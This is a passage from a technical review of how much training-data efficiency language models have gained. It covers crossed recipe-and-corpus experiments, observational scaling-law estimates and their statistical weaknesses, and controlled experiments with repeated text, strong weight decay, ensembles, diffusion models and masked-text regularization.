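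Readers also disagreed about what should count as data. An algorithm selected the text in the educational corpus used for nanochat, so one reader regarded the improvement as algorithmic. Another made the same argument about synthetic data, citing AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only from games it played against itself. These objections affect whether an improvement is credited to data or algorithms, but not the results of the crossed experiment, which measures the effect of replacing the text while keeping the recipe.

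The choice of performance measure makes a bigger difference. Byrnes argues that better training data raises benchmark scores a lot but only slightly lowers the loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text. If so, Patel and Han's result can't explain most of the progress others have measured in loss. Ho and colleagues, relying mainly on loss, estimated a gain of about threefold a year, while Patel and Han used benchmarks and found 1.57-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate doesn't include six years of better benchmark preparation, and Patel and Han's may miss improvements that mainly reduce loss.

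Scale is the other major difference, since some gains grow with compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a mixture-of-experts model saves only 10% of compute at 10²⁰ operations but has a compute multiplier of 4 at 10²⁵. Patel and Han stopped at 10¹⁹ operations, so their experiment would have shown no gain from a recipe that helped only above that level.

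Discussing their own result, Patel and Han say they think the main value of better recipes was to make large training runs possible. As models grow, training becomes unstable, and processors run short of memory or spend too long exchanging data. Several changes in the later recipes address these problems, so a test on small models shows little or none of their benefit. Savings in inference, such as those from the shared-memory form of attention in Llama 3, would not appear in Patel and Han's figures at any scale.

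Both effects would reduce the advantage of data in large models. The recipe multiplier would rise with scale, and the filtering multiplier would fall if poor text harms large models less. Patel and Han did not establish how quickly either changes, so their threefold advantage for data may not hold for the largest models. They call running the experiment at larger scales a priority for future work.

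### Evidence from the largest models

No AI company has published a similar comparison for its largest models. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's website, argues from how quickly competitors catch up. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers through its public interface, but they can't copy its training methods that way. The essay reasons that catching up should be harder if those methods were the main source of progress. This is weak evidence, because competitors can also learn training methods from published papers and from researchers who change jobs, or discover them independently.

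*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI, gives the loss of OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to about 0.76 for a recent model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an internal model. In this fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then roughly seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year.

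OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute. The published losses do not show how much came from larger runs, better recipes or better text. Testing the models on the same sample makes them comparable, but their training data still affects the results. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even with the same recipe. OpenAI warns that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the text they were trained on.

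Other companies' efficiency claims raise the same problem. Magic says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, and credits its pretraining recipe. If its corpus also differs from DeepSeek's, some of the saving may come from the data. Magic could measure how much by training a model on its own corpus with an open copy of DeepSeek's recipe.

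## Statistical estimates from published models

Researchers can estimate algorithmic progress without training any models. They collect published results from many years, fit a scaling formula with an added time trend, and calculate how much less compute or data a later model needs for the same performance. This approach covers larger models than the retraining experiments do. However, model size, training data and algorithms all changed together over those years, so their effects are hard to separate.

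Two studies, one on images and one on text, have estimated the gain in data efficiency separately. Both estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight or nine months, but their estimates for data differ.

### Image classifiers

In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu extended a dataset of 124 published models tested on ImageNet. They fitted this formula for accuracy:

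accuracy = σ(u) × σ(v)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first factor depends on compute and the second on the number of training images:

u = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

v = β₁ + β_year × (year − 2012) + β_data × ln(images)

Because the factors multiply, a shortage of data limits accuracy no matter how much compute the developer uses. If σ(v) is 0.8, accuracy can't exceed 80%. When both factors are close to 1, the error is roughly the sum of two penalties, as in the Chinchilla formula, but one depends on compute instead of model size.

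A year of progress raises v by the same amount as adding β_year/β_data to ln(images). This ratio is the growth rate of effective data, which is the actual number of images multiplied by the gain in efficiency since 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the rate at 38% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −47% to 134%. The rate compounds continuously, so at 38% effective data grows 1.46-fold in a year and doubles in about 22 months. Each year's algorithms would need 1.6 times as many images as the previous year's at the lower end of the interval, and about a quarter as many at the upper end. Because the interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that data efficiency improved.

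The evidence for compute is much stronger. Effective compute grew by an estimated 101% a year, with an interval from 25% to 215%, and Erdil and Besiroglu concluded that algorithmic progress had mainly saved compute.

Their definitions of data and compute partly explain this result. Each image in the training set counts once as data, however often a model sees it, while compute includes every pass. The 22-fold reduction in passes that Hernandez and Brown measured between AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0 would therefore count entirely as a compute saving.

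The training sets also varied too little for a good estimate of the data trend. AlexNet and two of its best-known successors, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-101, all used the same number of images. When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the formula to random resamples of their dataset, the data coefficients took unrealistic values about 5% of the time. To address this, they added a statistical penalty that pulls the coefficients toward zero.

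### Language models

Ho and colleagues applied a similar method to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, each with a published test result on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank. The two WikiText benchmarks share a test set of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is an older collection of mostly newspaper text. The main fit uses at most three models from any one paper, which excludes about 50 of the 231.

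They define effective data in year Y, relative to a reference year Y₀, as

D_eff = D × e^((β_year/β_data) × (Y − Y₀))

Effective parameters have the same form, with coefficients α_year and α_param. Putting both into the Chinchilla formula gives

L = (A / N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × (Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × (Y − Y₀))

Both penalties therefore shrink over time even if N and D stay the same. The preferred version omits the floor E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. It also gives each benchmark its own A and B.

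Effective data doubles when the exponential factor reaches 2, which takes

T_D = ln 2 × β_data / β_year

In the preprint, β_data is 0.040 and β_year is 0.036, so effective data grows about 2.5-fold a year and doubles about every 9.2 months. The corresponding coefficients for parameters are 0.068 and 0.004, which give a doubling time of almost 12 years. Adding the two growth rates gives a doubling time of about 8.7 months for effective compute, close to the reported median of 8.4 months. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that nearly all the progress came from better use of data.

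The models became more efficient overall, but the fit can't determine whether they made better use of data or of parameters. The 95% interval for β_year, the yearly trend in data efficiency, runs from −0.002 to 0.080. With β_data held at 0.040, the change in effective data could be anything from a 5% decline to more than sevenfold growth each year. The interval for the parameter trend also includes zero. In repeated fits to resampled data, one trend tended to be high when the other was low, but their sum was positive about 95% of the time.

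Ho and colleagues reached the same answer with a second test. They left out each model in turn, fitted several versions of the formula to the rest, and predicted the omitted model's result. The table shows the best average squared error for six versions.

| Progress allowed in the formula | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Separate trends for data and parameters (preferred) | 0.0486 |
| Better use of data only | 0.0487 |
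| Better use of parameters only | 0.0493 |
| Same percentage cut in both penalties | 0.0490 |
| Changing exponents only | 0.0630 |
| No progress | 0.0631 |

A formula in which only parameter efficiency improved predicts the results almost as well as one in which only data efficiency improved. The data-only formula's small advantage isn't reliable, because the parameter-only formula had the lower error (0.0522 compared with 0.0537) when Ho and colleagues used the same values of A and B for all three benchmarks.

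### Two versions of the estimate

Ho and colleagues revised the study for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In both versions, they report that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, but the preprint gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months and the NeurIPS version gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. The newer interval is much wider, even though a 90% interval is normally narrower than a 95% one. It corresponds to the compute requirement falling between 1.5-fold and 64-fold per year.

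Most of the difference arises because the preprint's interval is for the preferred formula alone, while the NeurIPS interval pools the results of several formulas. Ho and colleagues had also pooled formulas in the preprint, which already gave an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. In the revision, they pooled a wider set of formulas, used each one once and corrected errors in the data. The preferred formula now gives a compute doubling time of 6.1 months, and its new coefficients, 0.030 and 0.038, give a data doubling time of 6.6 months.

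They ran many checks on the compute estimate, but far fewer on how progress divides between data and parameters. Each check's published coefficients can be used to calculate a data doubling time.

| Version of the fit | Effective data doubles in | Effective compute doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred | 9.2 months | 8.4 months |
| Preprint, with a loss floor | 10.4 months | 8.8 months |
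| Preprint, allowing for related results in one paper | 16.1 months | 8.1 months |
| NeurIPS, preferred | 6.6 months | 6.1 months |
| NeurIPS, with a loss floor | 5.3 months | 5.4 months |
| NeurIPS, allowing for related results in one paper | 2.8 months | 4.5 months |
| NeurIPS, counting every token processed | 2.1 months | 3.0 months |

The compute estimates vary about threefold, and the data estimates nearly eightfold. In the last two rows, effective data grows faster than effective compute, which would require models to have become worse at using their parameters. That seems unlikely, so the shortest data doubling times are probably artifacts of the fitting method.

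Counting every token processed is also problematic because some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes over a small dataset, and later passes add much less than the first few. Ho and colleagues therefore preferred to use dataset size.

### Dividing the credit

Both studies use Shapley values, a method from game theory, to divide an improvement among its causes. A researcher can change the factors that differ between an old model and a new one, one at a time, in the fitted formula and record how much each change improves the predicted performance. The improvement from each factor depends on the order of the changes, so its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders.

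The experiment that crossed old and new recipes with old and new corpora is a simple example. On a logarithmic scale, the corpus accounts for 92% of the joint compute saving if it changes first and 52% if it changes second. Its Shapley share is the average of these, 72%, which leaves 28% for the recipe.

Ho and colleagues divide the fall in predicted perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) among four factors. The table gives some of the shares from their preprint and from the study of image classifiers. "The other resource" is compute for images and the number of parameters for text.

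| Comparison | More data | Better use of data | More of the other resource | Better use of the other resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 (images) | none | 5.2% | 35.1% | 59.7% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e (images) | 14.8% | 5.6% | 43.6% | 36.0% |
| 2012 RNN to 2016 LSTM (text) | 46.5% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 4.9% |
| 2012 RNN to Gopher, 2021 (text) | 29.8% | 19.3% | 48.4% | 2.5% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-3 (text) | 35.9% | 6.4% | 56.8% | 0.8% |

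The formula has no variable for architecture, so it treats the 2016 LSTM as an average model published four years after the 2012 RNN, a simple recurrent network. The 35.9% figure for data efficiency between the two models therefore does not measure the benefit of the LSTM architecture. Over four years, the fitted trend reduces the data penalty by 13% and the parameter penalty by less than 2%. The gap between 35.9% and 4.9% comes mostly from the two trend coefficients, neither of which differs significantly from zero.

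The data-efficiency share for the same pair rises to 43.8% in the NeurIPS version, which omits parameter efficiency because its share is almost always zero. Ho and colleagues describe the shares as illustrative because the calculation ignores uncertainty in the coefficients.

Adding a term for the transformer makes the division even less stable. In the preprint, this version estimates that switching to a transformer is equivalent to using about 7 times more compute. The remaining trends imply that each year effective data grew almost sevenfold while effective parameters shrank by about a third. Such a decline in effective parameters would mean that developers needed ever larger models to get the same benefit, which is hard to believe.

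### Why images and text give opposite answers

Much of the disagreement could be noise. Converted to the image study's units, the language preprint's estimate for effective data is 90% a year, well within the image study's interval of −47% to 134%. The two estimates of data efficiency are therefore statistically compatible, even though one study attributes progress mainly to compute and the other mainly to data.

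The same improvement also counts differently in each formula. Suppose a new optimizer reaches the old accuracy in half as many passes over the same dataset. In the image study, this is a compute saving. The language formula contains only model size and dataset size, so fewer passes don't affect it. If the developers use the time saved to train further and reach a lower loss, the improvement appears as better use of data or parameters.

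The image study also compares data with total compute, while the language study compares data with model size alone. Many ways of saving compute leave model size unchanged, so the small share for parameter efficiency in language doesn't contradict the large share for compute efficiency in images.

### Scale and date rise together

Later models usually had more data as well as better algorithms. Suppose training sets triple in size every year and the loss falls at a continuous rate of 8% a year. If β_data is 0.04, the extra data accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the fall (0.04 × ln 3), which leaves 3.6 for better algorithms. Dividing 0.036 by 0.04 gives a continuous growth rate in effective data of 90% a year, which is about 2.5-fold annual growth. If β_data is 0.06, the extra data accounts for 6.6 points and leaves 1.4, so effective data grows about 1.3-fold a year.

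Both values of β_data fall within the preprint's 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062. A higher value attributes more of the improvement to additional data and makes each remaining point of improvement equivalent to less data. A modest error in β_data can therefore change the data multiplier substantially.

The dataset includes some models from the same year that were trained on very different amounts of data, which helps separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms. But it has few models from before 2017, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the two effects remain hard to separate.

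Gains that grow with scale make the problem worse. The formula assumes that a year of progress multiplies effective data by the same factor for small and large models. If an algorithm helps only large models, and large models appear mostly in later years, its benefit appears in the fit as steady improvement over time. Gundlach and colleagues use this effect to explain most of the 22,000-fold compute gain implied by the preprint, and a later version of their study accounts for a 6,930-fold gain.

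Ho and colleagues tested formulas whose exponents change over time. Letting only the exponents change predicted the results no better than assuming no progress, and letting them change alongside the usual trends did not improve the predictions. They concluded that steeper curves had contributed little. However, they let the exponents vary only with the logarithm of the date, and exponents that depend on architecture or scale could behave differently. A separate version with different exponents for transformers predicted slightly worse than their preferred one.

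### New training text, old test sets

Early researchers often trained a model only on a benchmark's own training set, whereas later ones used much larger web corpora but kept the same test set. Training on a web corpus with a lot of Wikipedia text will lower the loss on WikiText even if the algorithm is no better.

Ho and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, without increasing the total amount of data, reduced perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10% a year, so this one change of corpus is equivalent to nearly four years of progress. GPT-2 came out before developers commonly included Wikipedia, so later models may look more efficient partly because their training text was more similar to the test text.

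The NeurIPS version of the paper classifies models by what they had trained on. About 85% had trained on a benchmark's training set but not its test set, about 2% on neither, and about 13% on the test text itself, which can make a model look much better than it is. Using only the 85% gave a compute doubling time of 5.7 months and coefficients that imply a data doubling time of 7.2 months. Test-set leakage therefore doesn't explain the result, but this check doesn't account for differences in the rest of the training text.

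Changes in how models are tested add further noise. Ho and colleagues estimate that splitting text into parts of words lowered perplexity by about 30% in one LSTM, and that reversing some of WikiText's formatting lowered it by about 10% in another model. Each year, longer contexts may have contributed 10% to 60% as much as the measured algorithmic progress. Adding the tokenizer's vocabulary size to the formula hardly changed the compute estimate.

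The formula could not separate better text from better use of text, even with a perfect test, and Ho and colleagues list this among their limitations. In the experiment that combined different training recipes with different corpora, newer corpora saved more compute than newer recipes, though the savings were measured on benchmarks instead of loss. Better text may therefore account for much of the estimated growth in effective data.

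### Selection bias

Developers choose how much data to use partly according to how good their algorithms are. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that this can bias the estimates in either direction. It adds to the formula a term for how much better or worse a laboratory's algorithm is than the average for its year, a difference that can't be observed directly in Ho and colleagues' data.

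If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' benefit to the additional data, so the estimate of β_data is too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. The opposite happens if a laboratory with a better algorithm uses less data because it is ahead of its competitors. Whitfill considers both cases plausible and says it is hard to know which is more common.

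Whitfill tested the size of the bias with simulated losses, using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues. The true growth in effective data was 45% a year in the simulation. The fitted estimate was only 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The 93% estimate is close to the 90% implied by the preprint, so a real rate half as fast could have produced the preprint's figure. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

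Whitfill also points out that the preprint's data exponent is 0.04, whereas controlled experiments give about 0.37. The growth rate of effective data is β_year/β_data, so using 0.37 for β_data would make the estimated rate about nine times smaller. He calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the studies could differ for many other reasons.

A ninefold correction is probably too large, because it changes β_data without changing β_year. In the earlier example, training sets triple every year and the loss falls at 8% a year. With an exponent of 0.37 and no loss floor, the extra data alone would lower the loss at about 41% a year, so the algorithms would have to be getting rapidly worse. With the preprint's coefficients, the algorithms would have to be getting worse whenever training sets grow by more than about 12% a year. Selection bias therefore can't plausibly explain the whole gap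 between 0.04 and 0.37.

Much of the gap more likely comes from omitting the loss floor, which also made Kaplan and colleagues' exponent look small. Omitting the floor lowers β_data and β_year by roughly the same proportion, so their ratio changes much less than either coefficient.

Ho and colleagues doubt that the floor matters, because including a floor gave nearly the same exponents. This was a weak test, because the fitted floor for WikiText-103 was zero, which would require perfectly predictable text. Ho and colleagues suggest instead that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves have similar slopes.

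Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the algorithm or the compute at random. Another solution would be to find an outside event that changed how much data or compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their algorithms.

### Later estimates of compute efficiency

More recent work estimates progress from benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each model a single capability score and compares it with the logarithm of training compute. For example, if using ten times as much compute adds 2 points, and newer methods add 1 point a year at fixed compute, then a year of progress is equivalent to using √10 (about 3.2) times as much compute.

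The main analysis estimates the benefit of more compute from three model families, with roughly five models in each. Models in one family share the same algorithms and data, so comparing them better isolates the effect of compute, but the sample is very small. An alternative analysis uses every model with a known compute budget and gives lower estimates of progress, 3.5-fold a year in one variant (95% interval 2.6 to 4.8) and 2.7-fold in another (1.1 to 6.5). Across all models, larger ones are often newer, so the estimated benefit of compute may include some of the benefit of better methods.

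None of these figures can be converted into a data multiplier, because the calculation uses only total compute and doesn't show whether a newer model saved compute by using fewer tokens or fewer parameters. The capability score also rises when developers improve their training text, so the compute figures include gains from both better recipes and better data.

Ho and colleagues tried a formula that predicts loss from compute alone, but its average squared error was 0.72, compared with 0.049 for their preferred formula. A compute-only formula predicts the same loss for a one-parameter model trained on 10²⁴ tokens as for a trillion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. It can work when models have similar ratios of parameters to tokens, but in their dataset this ratio varied by more than five orders of magnitude.

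If neither data efficiency nor parameter efficiency got worse, a compute saving of 3.5-fold a year is consistent with any data multiplier from 1 to 3.5. The square-root rule gives a multiplier of about 1.9, but the benchmark scores aren't enough to test the rule.

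## Training on limited data with abundant compute

Published results rarely show whether a newer model needed fewer tokens or fewer parameters, but a controlled experiment can. Researchers fix the amount of distinct text, let each training method use more compute until it stops helping, and convert the difference in loss into a data multiplier. This is the most direct way to measure the multiplier. Most such experiments are very small, and the NanoGPT Slowrun competition, which has similar rules, allows only 100 million tokens.

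### The value of repeated text

The simplest way to spend more compute on a fixed corpus is to train on it again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on subsets of the C4 web corpus for up to 1,500 passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

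They describe the declining value of repetition with a formula for effective data. Suppose each pass over U distinct tokens is worth a fraction δ less than the pass before. E passes are then worth

D′ = U × (1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(E−1)) = U × (1 − (1 − δ)^E) / δ

However many passes the model makes, this sum never exceeds U/δ. Muennighoff and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that is almost the same:

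D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

R is the number of repeats, one less than the number of passes. The constant R* sets how quickly repeated data loses value. They fitted R* at about 15, which corresponds to δ = 1/16. To predict the loss, they replaced D with D′ in the Chinchilla formula.

| Passes over the text | Effective data, as a multiple of the distinct text | Value of one more pass, relative to new text |
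|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 61% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 36% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 7% |
| no limit | 16 | 0% |

Training on the same text four times is almost as good as training once on four times as much distinct text. The returns fade quickly after about 16 passes, and no amount of repetition is worth more than having 16 times as much distinct text.

A similar formula describes models that are too large for their text. Parameters beyond the compute-optimal number lose value faster than repeated tokens do, so a developer short of text should increase the number of passes over it somewhat faster than model size. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this advice with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. The model sized by their formula had 27% fewer parameters than the one sized by the Chinchilla rule and reached a lower loss.

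Getting the most out of a small corpus takes a lot of compute. For a single pass over 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal model has about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and making roughly 20 to 60 passes over the data, which took about 7,000 times as much compute.

Other kinds of text can also make up part of the shortfall. When Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of the training text with Python code, the average score on 19 language tasks did not fall. They conclude that a developer could double the corpus by adding code, then train on it four times to get eight times as many usable tokens. But this result is about benchmark scores after training on a changed corpus, and someone still has to collect the code.

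The formula for effective data wrongly implies that more passes never do harm. In some runs, such as those with 44 passes, the loss began to rise partway through training. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that suitable regularization could prevent this.

### Overfitting and weight decay

Kim and colleagues tested regularization on 200 million tokens from DataComp-LM's filtered web corpus. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a model trained on that little text would have about 10 million parameters. They assumed unlimited compute, so they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

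They first followed standard practice, tuning the learning rate, the number of passes and the model size. More passes lowered the validation loss at first but then raised it, while the training loss kept falling. The model was overfitting, memorizing details of the training text that did not help it predict other text. Larger models overfitted sooner. The two smaller models did best with eight passes and the two larger ones with four. The 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one. The lowest validation loss was 3.75 nats.

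The standard training recipe already includes some weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A parameter stays large only if the training text repeatedly reinforces it, so the model is less likely to memorize details that appear only once or twice. Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, but Kim and colleagues found that the best values were 8 to 32 times higher.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
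|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, following

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would therefore have a loss of 3.43 nats, and the largest model they trained was already within about 0.04 of it.

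The steady improvement depended on tuning weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes over the data together for each model size. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's best weight decay at every size, loss no longer fell consistently as models grew. A researcher who keeps one setting fixed across sizes could therefore wrongly conclude that larger models don't help when text is scarce.

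### Ensembles

Developers can also use extra compute to train several models instead of one larger model. In an ensemble, every model trains on the same text but starts from different random weights and processes the text in a different order. To predict the next token, the ensemble averages its members' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

The excess loss of the ensembles fell roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of members. For models with 300 million parameters, the loss approached 3.34 nats as K grew, lower than the 3.43 predicted for a single infinitely large model. Three members were enough to beat 3.43. A possible explanation, from theoretical work by Allen-Zhu and Li, is that several features of the data can each support a good prediction, and each independently trained model tends to learn a different subset of them.

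The best settings for a member of an ensemble differ from those for a single model. Doubling the number of passes over the data and halving the weight decay made each member overfit more, but lowered the ensemble's limiting loss from 3.34 to 3.27 nats. Kim and colleagues then repeated this for four model sizes and extrapolated to infinitely many members of infinite size, which gave their lowest estimate, 3.17 nats.

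### From losses to data multipliers

To convert these losses into equivalent amounts of data, Kim and colleagues trained the standard recipe on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted the usual curve, E + B/D^β, to the best loss at each amount. A new recipe's multiplier is the number of tokens at which this curve reaches the recipe's loss, divided by 200 million.

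A floor of 1.9 nats and an exponent of 0.235, both within the range of their fits, roughly reproduce the calculation. The excess loss is then 1.85 nats for the standard recipe, 1.53 with strong weight decay and 1.27 with ensembles as well, which gives

(1.85 / 1.53)^(1/0.235) ≈ 2.2

(1.85 / 1.27)^(1/0.235) ≈ 5.0

The fitted curve itself gives 2.29 and 5.17.

| Recipe | Multiplier for the best model trained | Loss at infinite size | Multiplier at infinite size |
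|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | 2.09 | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.75 | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The multipliers of 2.09 and 3.75 are more reliable because they come from models that Kim and colleagues trained: a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and an ensemble of five such models, respectively. To match the four results, the standard recipe would need between about 400 million and 1.03 billion tokens, which is within the range they tested. The uncertainty in the other two multipliers therefore comes mostly from extrapolating to infinite size.

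For strong weight decay, this uncertainty seems small. When Kim and colleagues repeated the fit with different random seeds, the limit moved by at most 0.02 nats, which would change the multiplier by about 6%. They did not run the same check on the 3.17 limit, which is extrapolated from values that were themselves extrapolated. They advise readers to treat all the limits as rough estimates.

They also fitted a data curve to each new recipe, again using 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. All three exponents were between 0.23 and 0.24, and the floors were similar. If the exponents and floors are equal, the multiplier is (B_old/B_new)^(1/β) at every amount of data. (The paper prints this ratio upside down.) At an exponent of 0.235, a multiplier of 5.17 means the new recipe's coefficient is 32% lower.

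This is further, though not strong, evidence that better algorithms shift the data curve without making it steeper. Each curve has three constants fitted to only four points, which span an eightfold range of data. For the two new recipes, the points are extrapolations to infinite size.

The gains also appeared on benchmarks, which Kim and colleagues ran only after choosing their recipes. On three tests of science and everyday reasoning, their best ensemble scored about 9 points higher than the best model without strong regularization.

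In another experiment, Kim and colleagues reported a much larger multiplier, a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. They continued training Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token set of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full set.

The 17.5 multiplier is hard to compare with the others because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used mostly the original settings. With 4 billion tokens, smaller batches alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%, repeating the text raised it to 35.8%, and ensembling added the rest of the gain. Smaller batches might also have helped the model trained on 73 billion tokens. Strong weight decay didn't help in this experiment.

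### Do diffusion models use data better?

Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens, appeared to have an advantage on limited text. Different tokens are masked on each pass, so the models can keep learning from repeated text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, applied the effective-data formula to both diffusion models and ordinary autoregressive models, which predict each token from those before it. They found that diffusion models did better when both trained repeatedly on the same text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, reported the same result across several model sizes. They suggested that the advantage might be larger than measured, since the field had tuned its usual settings for autoregressive models.

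The usual weight decay of 0.1 was a poor setting for autoregressive models on repeated text. Xu and colleagues trained both types of model, each with 257 million parameters, on 100 million tokens, first with a weight decay of 0.1 and then with a much stronger one.

| Model | Loss with weight decay of 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

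Strong weight decay helped both models, but it helped the autoregressive one so much more that the diffusion model's 0.28-nat advantage disappeared. The two types also had similar losses at 140 million and 664 million parameters. Most of the reported advantage therefore came from comparing diffusion models with autoregressive models that were overfitting.

The final difference of 0.06 nats does not show that autoregressive models are better. The loss reported for the diffusion model is an upper bound, while the autoregressive model's loss is exact. Xu and colleagues also tuned weight decay on the autoregressive model and reused that value for the diffusion model, which might do better with its own settings.

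*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (Gao et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion by testing the parts of the method separately. Most of the diffusion models' data efficiency came from random masking. Dropout and weight decay gave autoregressive models similar gains, and these models sometimes outperformed the diffusion models.

### Adding masked text to ordinary training

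If masking works mainly as regularization, it might also help an autoregressive model. Xu and colleagues tested this by training on two versions of each passage, one complete and one with randomly masked tokens. The model predicts the next token in both, and training minimizes

loss on the complete text + λ × loss on the masked text

where λ sets the weight of the second task. With part of the context missing, the model can't rely as much on having memorized the exact passage. Once trained, it generates text in the ordinary way.

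On 100 million tokens, this method lowered the loss at every model size and with every random seed, even though the models already used strong weight decay. The loss fell by an average of 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million parameters and about 0.03 for the two largest, which had 664 million and 1.4 billion. The method also lowered the loss on code by 0.008 to 0.020 nats, with settings Xu and colleagues had tuned only on web text.

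The benchmark results are less convincing than the losses. The largest gain was on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, where the score rose from 45.1% to 55.3%. The original model therefore did worse than random guessing.

Xu and colleagues obtained their data multiplier of about 1.3 (1.28 to 1.34 for training sets of 200 to 400 million tokens) in two steps. They first estimated the loss of an infinitely large model with masking. They then calculated how much text an infinitely large model without masking would need to match it, using the fitted curve

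L(U) = 0.306 + 2.249 / U^0.125

where U is in billions of distinct tokens.

This multiplier depends more on extrapolation than its narrow range suggests. On the fitted curve, 1.28 times as much text lowers the loss by about 0.08 nats at 200 million tokens. The largest average gain at 100 million tokens was about 0.03 nats, equivalent to only about 1.08 times as much text on the same curve. The difference may be real, since masking helps larger models more, but Xu and colleagues did not train models large enough to confirm it.

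### Scarce data costs large models more

The Chinchilla formula fits this kind of training poorly. It predicts that moving from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by the same amount for every model, but larger models gained more in experiments by Xu and colleagues. A large model can use all the available text, while a small model can't make full use of even 100 million tokens.

Their alternative, SoftQ, combines the two limits before calculating the loss:

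L(N, U) = E + (A / N^ρ + B / U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

The constant ρ controls how strongly the scarcer resource determines the loss. If ρ equals α, the outer power is 1 and the formula becomes a simple sum, as in Chinchilla. If ρ is larger than α, the bigger of the two terms largely determines the loss, so adding more of the less scarce resource does little to reduce it. With unlimited text, the excess loss falls as N^(−α). With an infinitely large model, it falls as U^(−α/(1+α)). The two exponents are related in the same way as in the theory of separately learned skills.

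Xu and colleagues tested the formulas by fitting them to runs with up to 300 million tokens and predicting the loss at 400 million. SoftQ's typical error was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla and 0.033 for a version of the effective-data formula. SoftQ also fitted Kim and colleagues' runs best, with an error of 0.008 nats, compared with 0.040 for Chinchilla. Kim and colleagues had tuned their runs in the same way, so this is a useful independent check, but it provides little evidence about ordinary single-pass training.

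The interaction between model size and data matters for forecasts because the shortage of text limits performance more as compute grows and developers train larger models on the same text.

### Training on a model's own text

A developer can also use a trained model to write more text. Whether this saves data depends on what that model was trained on. If it was trained only on the original corpus, the resulting multiplier is a true saving, because no other text was used.

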